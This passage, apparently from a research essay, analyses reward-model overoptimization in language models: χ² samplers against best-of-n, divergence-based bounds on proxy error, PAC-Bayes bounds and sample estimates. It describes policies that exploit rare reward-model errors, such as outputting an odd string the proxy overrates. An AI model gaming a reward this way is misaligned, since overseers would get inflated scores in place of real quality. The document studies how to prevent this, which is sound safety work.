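The tasks were GSM8K (about 1,000 grade-school word problems), 512 problems from the harder MATH dataset, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, about 100 of each. The reference models were Phi-3-Mini, Phi-3-Small, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Four reward models served as proxies, from OASST with 1.4 billion parameters to ARMO-RM, based on Llama-3-8B. For each prompt, the researchers generated about 20,000 answers and ran both methods on random subsets of them.

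The table gives some of the results as relative percent changes in accuracy, so an increase from 40 to 44 percent correct counts as 10. The standard errors are 1 to 2 on GSM8K and about 4 to 10 on the other tasks.

| Model and task | OASST, χ² sampler | OASST, best-of-8,192 | ARMO-RM, χ² sampler | ARMO-RM, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9 | −5.6 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −0.7 | −5.6 | 21.1 | 16.2 |
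| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.2 | −12.1 | 53.2 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.3 | −1.7 | 24.6 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.3 | −20.1 | 91.4 | 102.1 |

With the weak reward model, selecting the best of 8,192 answers often made Mistral worse than no selection, and the χ² sampler prevented this. With a good reward model, the penalty mostly hurt performance. Of the 44 combinations the paper tabulates, the sampler had the higher average in 20 of the 22 with the two smaller reward models, but best-of-8,192 was ahead in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of these differences are within the noise, but the gap for Mistral on GSM8K with ARMO-RM, 53.2 against 63.7, is too large to be noise.

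The comparison favours the sampler, because it used the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-tuned n performs about as well as their method, which they attribute to the right-or-wrong scoring. So the experiments show that the sampler is safer than best-of-n when n is much too large, but not that it beats a well-chosen n. The sampler's losses to best-of-8,192 are a little odd, since it turns into best-of-N as β goes to zero. Presumably the researchers did not try small enough values of β.

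A large n can be harmless when the reward model gives its highest score to a right answer. On one GSM8K problem, ARMO-RM scored Gemma-2-2B's best right answer above all of its wrong ones. Best-of-n then picks a right answer once n is large enough, and a penalty on high scores can only delay that.

The sampler's accuracy stayed nearly steady as N grew, over a fair range of β, but avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning β. A smaller test used 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, where quality is a matter of degree. It could have separated the methods better, but the results were too noisy to show a significant difference. Huang and colleagues suggest grading whole proofs instead of final answers, because C_∞ should then be much larger than C.

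### Later sampling methods

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* disputes that best-of-n is suboptimal at all. It measures success by win rate, the chance of beating a competing answer, instead of by average reward. On that measure, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal both in its shortfall and in the number of draws it needs. It can still overoptimize when n is too large, so the paper offers a replacement for the χ² penalty, based on the divergence

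E_P[(w − M)₊].

This ignores density ratios up to a cap M and penalizes only the excess. A policy with no penalty has w ≤ M everywhere, and the highest-scoring such policy is the quantilizer from earlier, which picks at random from the top 1/M of answers. The paper's method needs neither the estimate of λ nor rejection sampling, and its performance does not fall as n grows. But M needs tuning, as β does, and the results are otherwise similar to those of best-of-n, so the paper concludes that best-of-n will probably remain the usual choice wherever a developer can tune n.

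*Best-of-Tails* (2026) also measures distance from the reference by χ², but it treats the penalty of Huang and colleagues, with its linear weights, as the pessimistic end of a range and looks for a method between optimism and pessimism. This is consistent with the experiments above, in which the linear weights helped when the reward model was weak and reduced accuracy when it was strong.

A Rényi penalty would be another way to adjust this. To sample from the policy given earlier as the best under a limit on D_α, it is enough to change the acceptance probability in the rejection step to ((U − λ)₊/(R_max − λ))^(1/(α−1)). Orders below 2 would favour the highest scores more strongly than the χ² sampler, and orders above 2 less strongly.

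## How much optimization a moment-based limit allows

The variance bound assumes only that the error has finite variance, and a developer can use it to keep the average error from rising by more than k standard deviations by holding χ² to at most k². Since KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), no policy within that limit has a KL above log(1 + k²). If the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its centred moment-generating function is no larger than a Gaussian's, the average error rises by at most σ√(2·KL), so the developer can accept any policy with a KL of up to k²/2.

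| Permitted rise in error | χ² limit | Highest KL within the χ² limit | KL limit for sub-Gaussian error | Largest gain in a Gaussian reward within the χ² limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 2σ | 4 | 1.61 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3σ | 9 | 2.30 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 5σ | 25 | 3.26 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| 10σ | 100 | 4.62 | 50 | 2.8 |

The last column applies to any reward that is Gaussian under P, in units of that reward's standard deviation. Within the KL limit, the largest gain is k. So a developer who tolerates 10σ of error and knows that the error is sub-Gaussian can raise a Gaussian proxy score by up to 10 standard deviations, while one who knows only the error's variance can raise it by at most 2.8.

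For small shifts, the limits χ² ≤ k² and KL ≤ k²/2 admit almost the same policies. If w = 1 + h with h small, then w log w is about h + h²/2, and h averages zero under P, so KL is about χ²/2. In the first row of the table, the χ² limit allows 0.69 nats and the KL limit 0.5, but a policy has to discard half of the reference model's answers to reach 0.69, which is not a small shift. With Gaussian error, such a policy raises the average error by at most 0.8σ.

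The KL and χ² limits differ more for large shifts because KL grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. Raising k from 5 to 10 adds 37.5 nats to the KL limit for sub-Gaussian error, but only 1.4 nats to the highest KL that the χ² limit allows.

### The shape of the policy

The value log(1 + k²) is a ceiling, and most policies at the χ² limit have a lower KL. As noted earlier, a policy that simply keeps the top-scoring answers reaches the ceiling. For a Gaussian whose mean moves by m standard deviations, KL = m²/2 and 1 + χ² = e^(m²), so

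KL = ½ log(1 + χ²),

which is half the ceiling. Four policies with a χ² of about 100 show the range:

| Policy | KL |
|---|---|
| Keep the top 1 in 101 answers | 4.6 |
| Best-of-201 | 4.3 |
| Shift a Gaussian score by 2.1 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| One time in a hundred, give a one-in-a-million answer | 0.08 |

The variance bound is 10σ for all four, but they raise the average proxy score by different amounts. If the proxy scores are Gaussian, keeping the top 1 in 101 answers raises the average by 2.7 standard deviations, while the shift raises it by 2.1. Much of the shift's χ² comes from very large ratios for a few top answers, which add little to the average.

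### Long answers

If the tokens in an answer are independent, their KL values add, while their values of 1 + χ² multiply. This is because the density ratio w of the whole answer is the product of the token ratios, so its logarithm is a sum and the average of w² is a product of averages.

Raising the probability of a token from 50 to 57 percent gives a per-token χ² of about 0.02 and a KL of about 0.01 nats. Over 500 such tokens, the KL adds up to 5 nats, while 1 + χ² grows to 1.02^500, or about 20,000. The variance bound for the whole answer is then 141σ, even though each token's probabilities change only slightly. KL is close to half of log(1 + χ²) here, as for the Gaussian shift, because log w is a sum of many small terms and so is approximately Gaussian.

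To stay within 3σ, the per-token χ² can be at most 0.0046 over 500 tokens and 0.00046 over 5,000. The per-token KL allowed under a sub-Gaussian limit also shrinks in inverse proportion to length. But the variance bound grows much faster when a developer exceeds the limit. At a fixed per-token shift, doubling the length multiplies the sub-Gaussian bound by 1.4 but raises a variance bound of 141σ to about 20,000σ.

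Real tokens depend on the ones before them, so the product rule becomes an upper bound. If the per-token χ² is at most c in every context, 1 + χ² for T tokens is at most (1 + c)^T. Li and Liu (2025) give this rate for the variance of importance-sampling weights, the density ratios a trainer uses to reweight answers from a slightly different version of the model. Practitioners know the problem from unstable training. In *VESPO*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list token-level clipping and sequence-level normalization among the existing remedies.

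Training also doesn't shift every token equally. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, more than 83 percent of token positions showed almost no change in the version trained with DAPO, a method with no KL penalty. The share was above 98 percent in the version trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. The changes were larger near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end.

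Whether this sparsity keeps χ² low depends on how the few changed tokens change. Take two policies that each alter ten tokens of an answer:

- The first makes a token certain that previously had a probability of 60 percent. Each change has a KL of 0.51 and multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.67.
- The second raises a token from 10 to 50 percent, as in the two-outcome example. Each change also has a KL of 0.51 but multiplies 1 + χ² by 2.78.

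Both policies have a total KL of 5.1 nats, but the first has a χ² of 164 and the second has a χ² of about 27,000, so their variance bounds are 13σ and 165σ.

The Qwen team found that reinforcement learning mostly moves probability among tokens that were already candidates, which suggests moderate ratios. But DAPO also overrode some predictions the original model was confident about, and those changes can involve very large ratios. The team measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed log 2 for any token, so we can't tell from its results how large the ratios were.

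### Reported distances

A reported KL gives a lower bound on χ², because KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) implies χ² ≥ e^KL − 1. The next table converts several KL values. The fourth column assumes that the shift is spread evenly over many tokens, which makes χ² about e^(2·KL) − 1.

| KL of the whole answer | Smallest possible χ² | Variance bound at that χ² | Variance bound for an even shift | Limit for Gaussian error |
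|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.30σ | 0.43σ | 0.41σ |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.3σ | 2.5σ | 1.4σ |
| 5 | 147 | 12σ | 148σ | 3.2σ |
| 10 | 22,025 | 148σ | 22,000σ | 4.5σ |
| 16.8 | 20 million | 4,400σ | 20 million σ | 5.8σ |

The first and last rows come from a single measurement. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school word problems, the KL from the reference policy grew from 0.013 in the first 20 steps to 0.084 in the last 20. If 0.084 is the KL of a whole answer, the variance bound could be as low as 0.30σ. But reinforcement-learning code often logs the average KL per token, in which case a 200-token answer would have a KL of 16.8 nats.

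A second run, on the harder MATH problems, reached only 0.003. Even if this is a per-token figure, the total over 200 tokens is 0.6 nats, which gives a variance bound of roughly 0.9σ to 1.5σ. *Closing the Loop* treats such small values as an early sign that a run is unlikely to improve the model. Of these two runs, the one with the tighter bound was therefore the one whose policy had learned very little.

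For RLHF with PPO, 10 nats is a reasonable round number for the KL divergence from the reference. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO typically ends much further from the reference in KL than best-of-n does, and even best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats. At 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,025, so the variance bound on the rise in error is at least 148σ.

These conversions give only a minimum for χ², since a KL value sets no maximum on it. KL also doesn't predict the outcome of training well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models with an objective that has no reference policy. At similar KL, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not immediately collapse. Differences in χ² might explain this, but so might how each model responded to the reward.

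Measuring χ² directly would be better, but a logged value called χ² may be a different quantity. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, describes a sequence-level χ² built from the geometric mean of the token ratios. This χ² compares the policy in training with the copy that generates answers, so P is not the reference policy. The geometric mean also removes the growth of χ² with answer length. In the 500-token example, the average square of that mean is about 0.98. Subtracting 1, as in the definition of χ², gives −0.02, whereas the χ² of the whole answer is about 20,000.

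### Are the bounds vacuous?

The objection is that the variance bound permits almost any error at the distances where RLHF operates. A limit of 148σ gives no assurance. If a reward model's scores lie in a fixed range, a developer already knows without a theorem that the error cannot grow that much.

Other guarantees for language models also become loose for long answers. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the improvement a trainer predicts from old samples and the real improvement. For an answer of 4,096 tokens with a per-token KL of at most 0.0001, the classical bound on this gap is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's own bounds reduce it to 8.2, or 4.1 with extra information about the shift, but both still exceed the reward's whole range. The variance bound does better here, because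 the KL of the whole answer is at most 0.41 nats, which gives about 1.1σ for an even shift. The variance bound is therefore useless for long answers only when the policy has moved far.

Even for those policies, a χ² penalty can change which policy training selects. A KL penalty treats the two ten-token policies above alike. If their proxy gains are equal, a χ² penalty strongly prefers the first, which never makes an answer more than 165 times likelier, to the second, which can make one almost 10 million times likelier. The bounds, 13σ for the first and 165σ for the second, are too loose to certify anything, but they rank the policies sensibly. This fits the finding of Laidlaw and colleagues that χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients. The ranking supports using the penalty but doesn't make the guarantee any tighter, so the case for χ² has to rest on experiments, whose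 results have been mixed.

A developer can also switch to another order of Rényi divergence after training. For Gaussian error and an even shift of 10 nats, an order close to 1 lowered the bound from about 22,000 to 4.7. The improvement is smaller when the tail is heavy. For Pareto error of index 3 and the same shift, the variance bound limits the average error to about 19,000. Only moments of order below 3 are finite, and the best choice, q ≈ 2.9, still gives a bound of about 620, compared with an average of 1.5 under the reference policy.

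In some cases, it helps to measure more than KL. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how well a pre-trained model covers the answers in its training data. In a graph reasoning task, KL grew in proportion to answer length, which implied that best-of-n would need exponentially more draws for longer answers, yet best-of-n succeeded. The share of data answers whose probability under the model was at least N times too low hardly depended on length, and it predicted success better. Chen and colleagues point out that KL is only the mean of the log-ratio, while this share describes its tail.

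The same idea applies to an optimized policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, answers with w ≤ M add at most √M · √(E_P[X²]) to the average size of the error under Q. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million answer one time in a hundred, M = 1 covers 99 percent of the answers, which together contribute at most the root mean square error under P. The developer then has to limit the error only on the remaining 1 percent, for instance by clipping the reward. The method doesn't help for an even shift of 10 nats, because about half of the policy's answers have a ratio above 22,000.

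Much of the variance bound's apparent looseness reflects real risk. At every χ², some two-valued error attains the bound, so no limit below 148σ can hold for all errors at a χ² of 22,025. Knowing the tail helps somewhat. If the error is Pareto with index 3, the exact worst case at this χ² is a rise of 59σ. A developer who cannot rule out such a tail, and cannot accept a rise of 59σ, has to optimize less or change the reward. The Gaussian formula gives a lower limit, 4.5σ, but that limit does not hold for an error with this tail.

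### The cap on true reward

The derivation of the variance bound never uses the fact that X is an error. With the true reward V in its place, and σ_V for the standard deviation of V under P,

E_Q[V] − E_P[V] ≤ σ_V√χ².

A limit on χ² therefore caps the benefit of optimization as well as the harm. Holding χ² to 0.01, which kept a one-in-a-million behaviour below one in 10,000, also limits the rise in true reward to a tenth of a standard deviation.

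Raising the limit on χ² raises both caps in proportion to √χ², but the attainable benefit usually grows more slowly. If V is Gaussian, going from χ² = 1 to χ² = 100 multiplies the permitted error by 10 but the largest gain by only 3. When only the variance of the error is known, most of the benefit comes at small values of χ².

Some large improvements need little χ². On a problem where answers are either right or wrong, raising the accuracy from p to q requires a χ² of at least (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), by the formula for rare behaviours, and a policy can attain this minimum.

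| Change in accuracy on one problem | Smallest χ² | Variance bound on the rise in error | Limit for Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 80% | 0.67 | 0.8σ | 0.8σ |
| 10% to 90% | 7.1 | 2.7σ | 1.9σ |
| 1% to 90% | 80 | 8.9σ | 2.8σ |
| 0.01% to 90% | 8,100 | 90σ | 4.0σ |

A moment-based limit allows enough optimization to make a model reliable at things it already does fairly often. Teaching it something it almost never does moves it so far from the original model that a variance-based guarantee is of little use.

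Real training runs move further than these minimums because they also change style, length and other features unrelated to correctness. It is unclear how much further. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty tends toward ones close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up much further away. This is encouraging, but they measured KL with the two policies swapped, averaging under the original model. That quantity gives no lower bound on χ². For a policy that drops the worse half of the original model's answers, it is infinite, although χ² is only 1.

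## What finite samples can establish

The bounds so far assume that we know the standard deviation σ of the error under the reference policy and the χ² divergence of the optimized policy from the reference. In practice, both are estimated from samples. The error can also come partly from sampling, when an answer's proxy score is an average over a limited number of ratings or tests. Learning theory has bounds for this kind of sampling error that need only a finite variance.

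### Averages of noisy ratings

Suppose a model writes programs, and a program's proxy score is its average result on n randomly drawn test cases. The program's true reward is its average result over all the cases it could meet. The more programs the model searches through, the more likely it is to find one that did well on those n cases by luck. A learner that picks a predictor because it fits n training examples has the same problem.

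PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") cover learners that end up with a distribution over predictors instead of a single one. The analyst fixes one distribution in advance, called the prior. The learner then uses the data to choose another, the posterior. With high probability, the bound limits the gap between training loss and expected loss for every posterior at once. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes these bounds as a generalization of the union bound, which pays for a search over M predictors with a term in log M. In a PAC-Bayes bound, a divergence between posterior and prior takes the place of log M. The terms translate as follows:

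| PAC-Bayes | Optimizing a proxy |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Output |
| Prior | Reference policy P |
| Posterior | Optimized policy Q |
| Training examples | Ratings or test cases |
| Training loss | Proxy reward U, with the sign reversed |
| Expected loss | Average over unlimited ratings, with the sign reversed |

The early bounds used KL and assumed bounded losses. In 2014 Honorio and Jaakkola proved one with χ² for predictions that are simply right or wrong, and in 2016 Bégin and others found a proof scheme based on Rényi divergence, again for bounded losses. Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, extended that scheme to losses with finite moments. At order 2, their result in the present notation is that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every policy Q satisfies

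|E_Q[U] − E_Q[V]| ≤ √(κ(1 + χ²)/(nε)).

Here V is the average over unlimited ratings, and κ is the variance of a single rating, averaged over answers from P, or any upper bound on that average.

To prove the bound, let Δ = |U − V| be the sampling error of an answer's score. By the uncentred variance bound, E_Q[Δ] is at most √((1 + χ²) · E_P[Δ²]). The value of E_P[Δ²] depends on the ratings collected, but its expected value is at most κ/n because averaging n independent ratings divides the variance by n. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/ε times its expected value with probability at most ε, so E_P[Δ²] is at most κ/(nε) with probability at least 1 − ε. This event doesn't depend on Q, so the bound also holds for a policy that the developer chose after seeing the ratings.

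For κ = 1, n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and χ² = 49 (roughly the χ² of best-of-100), the bound is √(50/50) = 1.0. An average of 1,000 ratings has a standard deviation of only 0.03, but optimization multiplies this by √50 ≈ 7.1, and requiring 95 percent confidence multiplies it by a further √20 ≈ 4.5.

Alquier and Guedj show that the bound keeps its 1/√n rate, with a larger constant, for a sequence of dependent ratings if the dependence between distant ratings dies out fast enough. If ten people with stable tastes supply 100 ratings each, the dependence doesn't die out, and the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 1,000.

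They also find the posterior that minimizes the bound. For rewards at order 2, this is the thresholded policy with w proportional to (U − λ)₊, where λ solves E_P[(U − λ)₊²] = κ/(nε). The threshold λ is also the guaranteed average of V. For example, suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under P and a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.2. With n and ε as before, λ = 0.87. The policy's average proxy score is 0.96 at a χ² of about 9. With 95 percent confidence, its true average is at least 0.87, compared with a proxy average of 0.5 under the reference policy.

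The limits above apply only to noise. If raters as a group overrate fluent answers with invented citations, the average of a million ratings overrates them just as much. Suppose a rating equals V + b + noise, where V is now the reward the developers care about and b is a systematic bias that depends on the answer. The bound on the noise shrinks as n grows, but the variance bound for b does not depend on n. If b has a standard deviation of 0.5 under P, it can raise the average error by up to 3.5 at χ² = 49. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 ratings per answer lowers the limit on the noise from 1.0 to 0.1, but the limit for b stays at 3.5.

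### The price of confidence

PAC-Bayes bounds for bounded losses depend on the failure probability ε through log(1/ε). The bound here scales with 1/√ε, so it grows much faster as ε shrinks. In the example, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the bound from 1.0 to 10.

Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, can be almost exact for an average of heavy-tailed ratings. Suppose one rating in 20,000 is 141 and the rest are 0, so the variance is about 1. A batch of 1,000 ratings contains a large one about 5 percent of the time, and that single rating raises the average by 0.14. At a failure probability of 5 percent, Chebyshev's inequality also gives a deviation of 0.14.

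The factor 1/√ε makes the bound looser than necessary if ratings of different answers are independent and P spreads over very many answers. Rare, extreme ratings then largely average out in E_P[Δ²], which stays near κ/n unless a few enormous ratings dominate it. Without the factor, the bound in the example would be 0.22. This averaging does not happen when all programs share the same test cases, because one extreme case can distort every score at once.

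Finite higher moments can also tighten the bound. The general form of Alquier and Guedj's theorem uses Hölder's inequality, and the failure probability ε enters the bound as ε^(−1/q) when the moment of order q is finite. For Gaussian ratings and best-of-100, the bound falls from 1.0 at q = 2 to 0.22 at q = 4 and 0.12 at q = 10.

Ohnishi and Honorio claim a better result from the variance alone. One of their bounds grows with the fourth root of 1 + χ² instead of the square root, and another adds χ² and 1/ε² under the square root where the older bound multiplies χ² by 1/ε. However, the proof has a gap. It bounds each predictor's error separately, with probability 1 − ε, and then treats that bound as if it held for the average over all predictors.

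A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Let P choose uniformly among a million answers, each with 1,000 independent ratings, and let a rating be 31,623 with probability one in a billion and 0 otherwise. The variance of a rating is then 1. With probability 63 percent, at least one of the billion ratings is large. The answer that received it has an average score of at least 31.6, although its true value is nearly zero. A policy that always gives this answer has 1 + χ² equal to one million. At ε = 0.05, the two bounds limit the difference between average score and true value to 4.5 and 22, so both fail far more than 5 percent of the time. The older bound allows a difference of up to 141.

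### Capped ratings and robust averages

Averaging the ratings differently can recover the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, divides each rating by a scale s and passes the result through a function that is close to the identity near zero and flat beyond ±√2. The estimate is s times the average of these outputs. It is within √(2 · m · log(1/δ)/n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where m is the mean square of a rating.

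For 1,000 ratings with a mean square of 1 and a total failure probability of 5 percent, s is about 11.6, and no rating counts for more than 11. The error is at most 0.086, compared with 0.14 from Chebyshev's inequality for the ordinary average. At a failure probability of one in 10,000, the two limits are 0.14 and 3.2. The first limit depends on the mean square, not the variance, so a large offset common to all the ratings would weaken it. Holland estimates the offset from part of the data and subtracts it from the rest, which removes most of it.

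Holland's PAC-Bayes bound for this estimator uses KL and log(1/ε) and needs three finite moments. In the running example, with KL at its maximum of log 50 ≈ 3.9, the bound's main terms total about 0.27. The bound also includes a term for the quality of the prior, and *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) points out that this term may grow with n.

In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) cap the losses, an idea from Alquier's 2006 doctoral thesis. They bound the capped part with standard tools for bounded losses and use the finite moment to bound the excess above the cap. In the running example, if losses are non-negative and every predictor's loss has a mean square of at most 1, their method with a cap of about 6 shows that the true average loss is at most 1.58 times the measured one plus 0.33. Lowering ε to 0.0005 raises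 the 0.33 only to 0.37.

This bound gives only an upper limit on the true loss. It therefore suits tasks where the outcome can be far worse than usual but not far better. It would not apply to the counterexample above, where rare ratings were far too high.

KL is enough here, even though a KL limit fails for heavy-tailed error, because these bounds require a limit on the mean square that holds for every answer. No answer can then have much noisier ratings than the rest, so capping the ratings makes the noise in every score small. The policies that defeat a KL limit exploit errors that vary without limit from one answer to another. Systematic bias can vary this way, so a developer who caps the ratings to control the noise may still need χ² or a Rényi divergence for the bias.

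### Estimating the variance of the error

To estimate σ, a developer draws answers from the reference policy, obtains the true reward V for each, and computes the variance of U − V. The labels for V have to come from a more accurate source than the proxy, such as experts with time to check every citation. Independent mistakes in the labels add to the measured variance and make the bound too large. If the labels share mistakes with the proxy, those mistakes cancel in the subtraction and the bound is too small. Shared mistakes are likely when the people who produced the training data also do the checking.

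Rare errors cause more trouble because a sample can miss them entirely. Suppose the reward model adds 1,000 points to answers that contain a certain odd string, which the reference policy produces with probability 10^(−8), and is otherwise perfect. The variance of the error is 0.01, but a sample of 100,000 answers has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no such string, in which case the estimated variance is zero. At χ² = 10,000, the variance bound with the correct σ of 0.1 allows an average error of about 10. A policy can reach this average error by producing the string in 1 percent of its answers, which is the most that Liu and colleagues' inequality for rare behaviours allows at this χ². The KL of such a policy is only 0.13 nats.

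A sound calculation has to allow for errors the sample missed. If an event doesn't occur in N independent draws, then with 95 percent confidence its probability is at most about 3/N. If no error can exceed M, the unseen errors can therefore raise the average error under Q by as much as about M√(3χ²/N). With M = 1,000, N = 100,000 and χ² = 10,000, that is about 550, even though the true worst case is 10. The next table gives the number of labelled reference answers needed to keep this addition below 1 point, assuming no large error appears among them.

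| Largest possible error M | Labels needed at χ² = 49 | Labels needed at χ² = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15,000 | 3 million |
| 100 | 1.5 million | 300 million |
| 1,000 | 150 million | 30 billion |

Only the first entry looks practical. It assumes that the developer clips the scores, that the true reward also has a limited range, and that optimization is no harder than best-of-100.

If the error has no maximum, a sample alone can't certify its variance, because an error of size M with probability 1/M adds about M to the variance, and the sample will probably miss it once M is large enough. A robust average doesn't solve this, since Holland's estimator needs an upper limit on the mean square in advance. Using it to estimate E_P[X²] would require an upper limit on E_P[X⁴], which is harder to justify than a value for E_P[X²] itself. Ohnishi and Honorio give an interval for averages under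 Q that estimates the second moment from the sample, but they assume a smooth quantity and a reference distribution with light tails, which excludes the errors at issue here. A fitted tail can't replace the missing data either, because estimates of the tail index have proved unstable.

Even with finite variance and no hidden spikes, the estimate converges slowly. Pareto error with index 3 has an infinite fourth moment, and the typical error of its sample variance shrinks like N^(−1/3) instead of N^(−1/2), so using a thousand times more labels reduces that error only by a factor of ten.

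### Estimating chi-squared

Estimating χ² requires no labels. Given a trained policy's density ratios w, from token probabilities or a discriminator, one can average w² − 1 over answers from P or w − 1 over answers from Q.

Averaging over samples from P is a poor way to estimate χ². If Q gives an answer one time in a hundred that P gives one time in a million, χ² is about 100. Ten thousand samples from P will probably not include that answer, and since every other answer has w = 0.99, the estimate will then be −0.02. A thousand samples from Q will include it about ten times, with w = 10,000 each time, so the estimate will be about 100, give or take a third of that.

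Averaging over Q fails when the exploited answers are rare under Q too. The policy that exploited Pareto errors above one million did so in one answer in 3,200 and had a χ² of about 10^11. A sample of 1,000 of its answers has a 73 percent chance of containing no such error, in which case the estimate is near zero.

χ² is also hard to estimate for less extreme policies. For an even shift of 10 nats, log w is approximately Gaussian under Q, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4.5, and the average of w under Q, which equals 1 + χ², is e^20, or 485 million. Most of that average comes from answers with log w around 30, which appear a few times in a million. An estimate from 1,000 answers is typically around a tenth of the true value, which puts the variance bound at about a third of its correct value. The same 1,000 answers give the KL to within about 0.14 nats. An estimate of χ² from sampled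 ratios is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a measurement, and a developer who relies on the variance bound should prefer methods that cap w by design.

### How far reference answers can be reused

Labelled reference answers can also serve to estimate the average error of a new policy directly. Weighting each answer's error by w gives an estimate of E_Q[X] without any new labels, a technique called importance sampling. If the errors are unrelated to the weights, the weighted average of N answers has a variance of about σ²(1 + χ²)/N. This is the variance of a plain average over

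N/(1 + χ²)

answers, which statisticians call the effective sample size. At χ² = 49, 1,000 labelled answers are worth 20. That is easy to see for a policy that keeps the top 2 percent of the reference policy's answers, since only about 20 of the 1,000 are answers it could give.

Practitioners usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights, as (Σw)²/Σw². This has the same problem as estimating χ² from a sample. For the policy with the one-in-a-million answer, a sample of 1,000 from P almost always misses that answer, so all the weights are equal and the estimate is 1,000. The correct value is about 10.

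Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that importance sampling needs about e^KL samples if log w usually stays close to its mean under Q. Typical answers from Q then have a density ratio near e^KL, so P produces answers of that kind about once in e^KL draws. For a policy that keeps the top 2 percent, e^KL and 1 + χ² are both 50. For an even shift of 10 nats, e^KL is about 22,000, but log w varies widely, so reaching five-sixths of the policy's answers takes about 2 million samples. That is still far fewer than the 485 million implied by χ².

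Despite this result, KL is not a safe measure of distance for heavy-tailed error. A sample of that size covers what Q usually produces, and an estimate based on it is accurate only if the error on the remaining answers is moderate. The policy with the one-in-a-million answer has an e^KL of 1.09. A handful of reference answers is enough to represent 99 percent of its output, but they don't include the answer that may account for all the error.

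The alternative is to label answers from the optimized policy. If N of its answers contain no large error, unseen large errors add at most about 3M/N to the average, and this bound doesn't depend on χ². For M = 1,000, keeping it below 1 point takes 3,000 labels, compared with the 150 million reference answers in the table at χ² = 49. Fresh labels are clearly better for checking one finished policy, but they certify only that policy. If the developer uses them to choose among many policies or to continue training, the chosen policy may have done well by luck, and the labels become another proxy. Labels on reference answers, together with a limit on χ², cover every policy within the limit, including those training has not yet produced.
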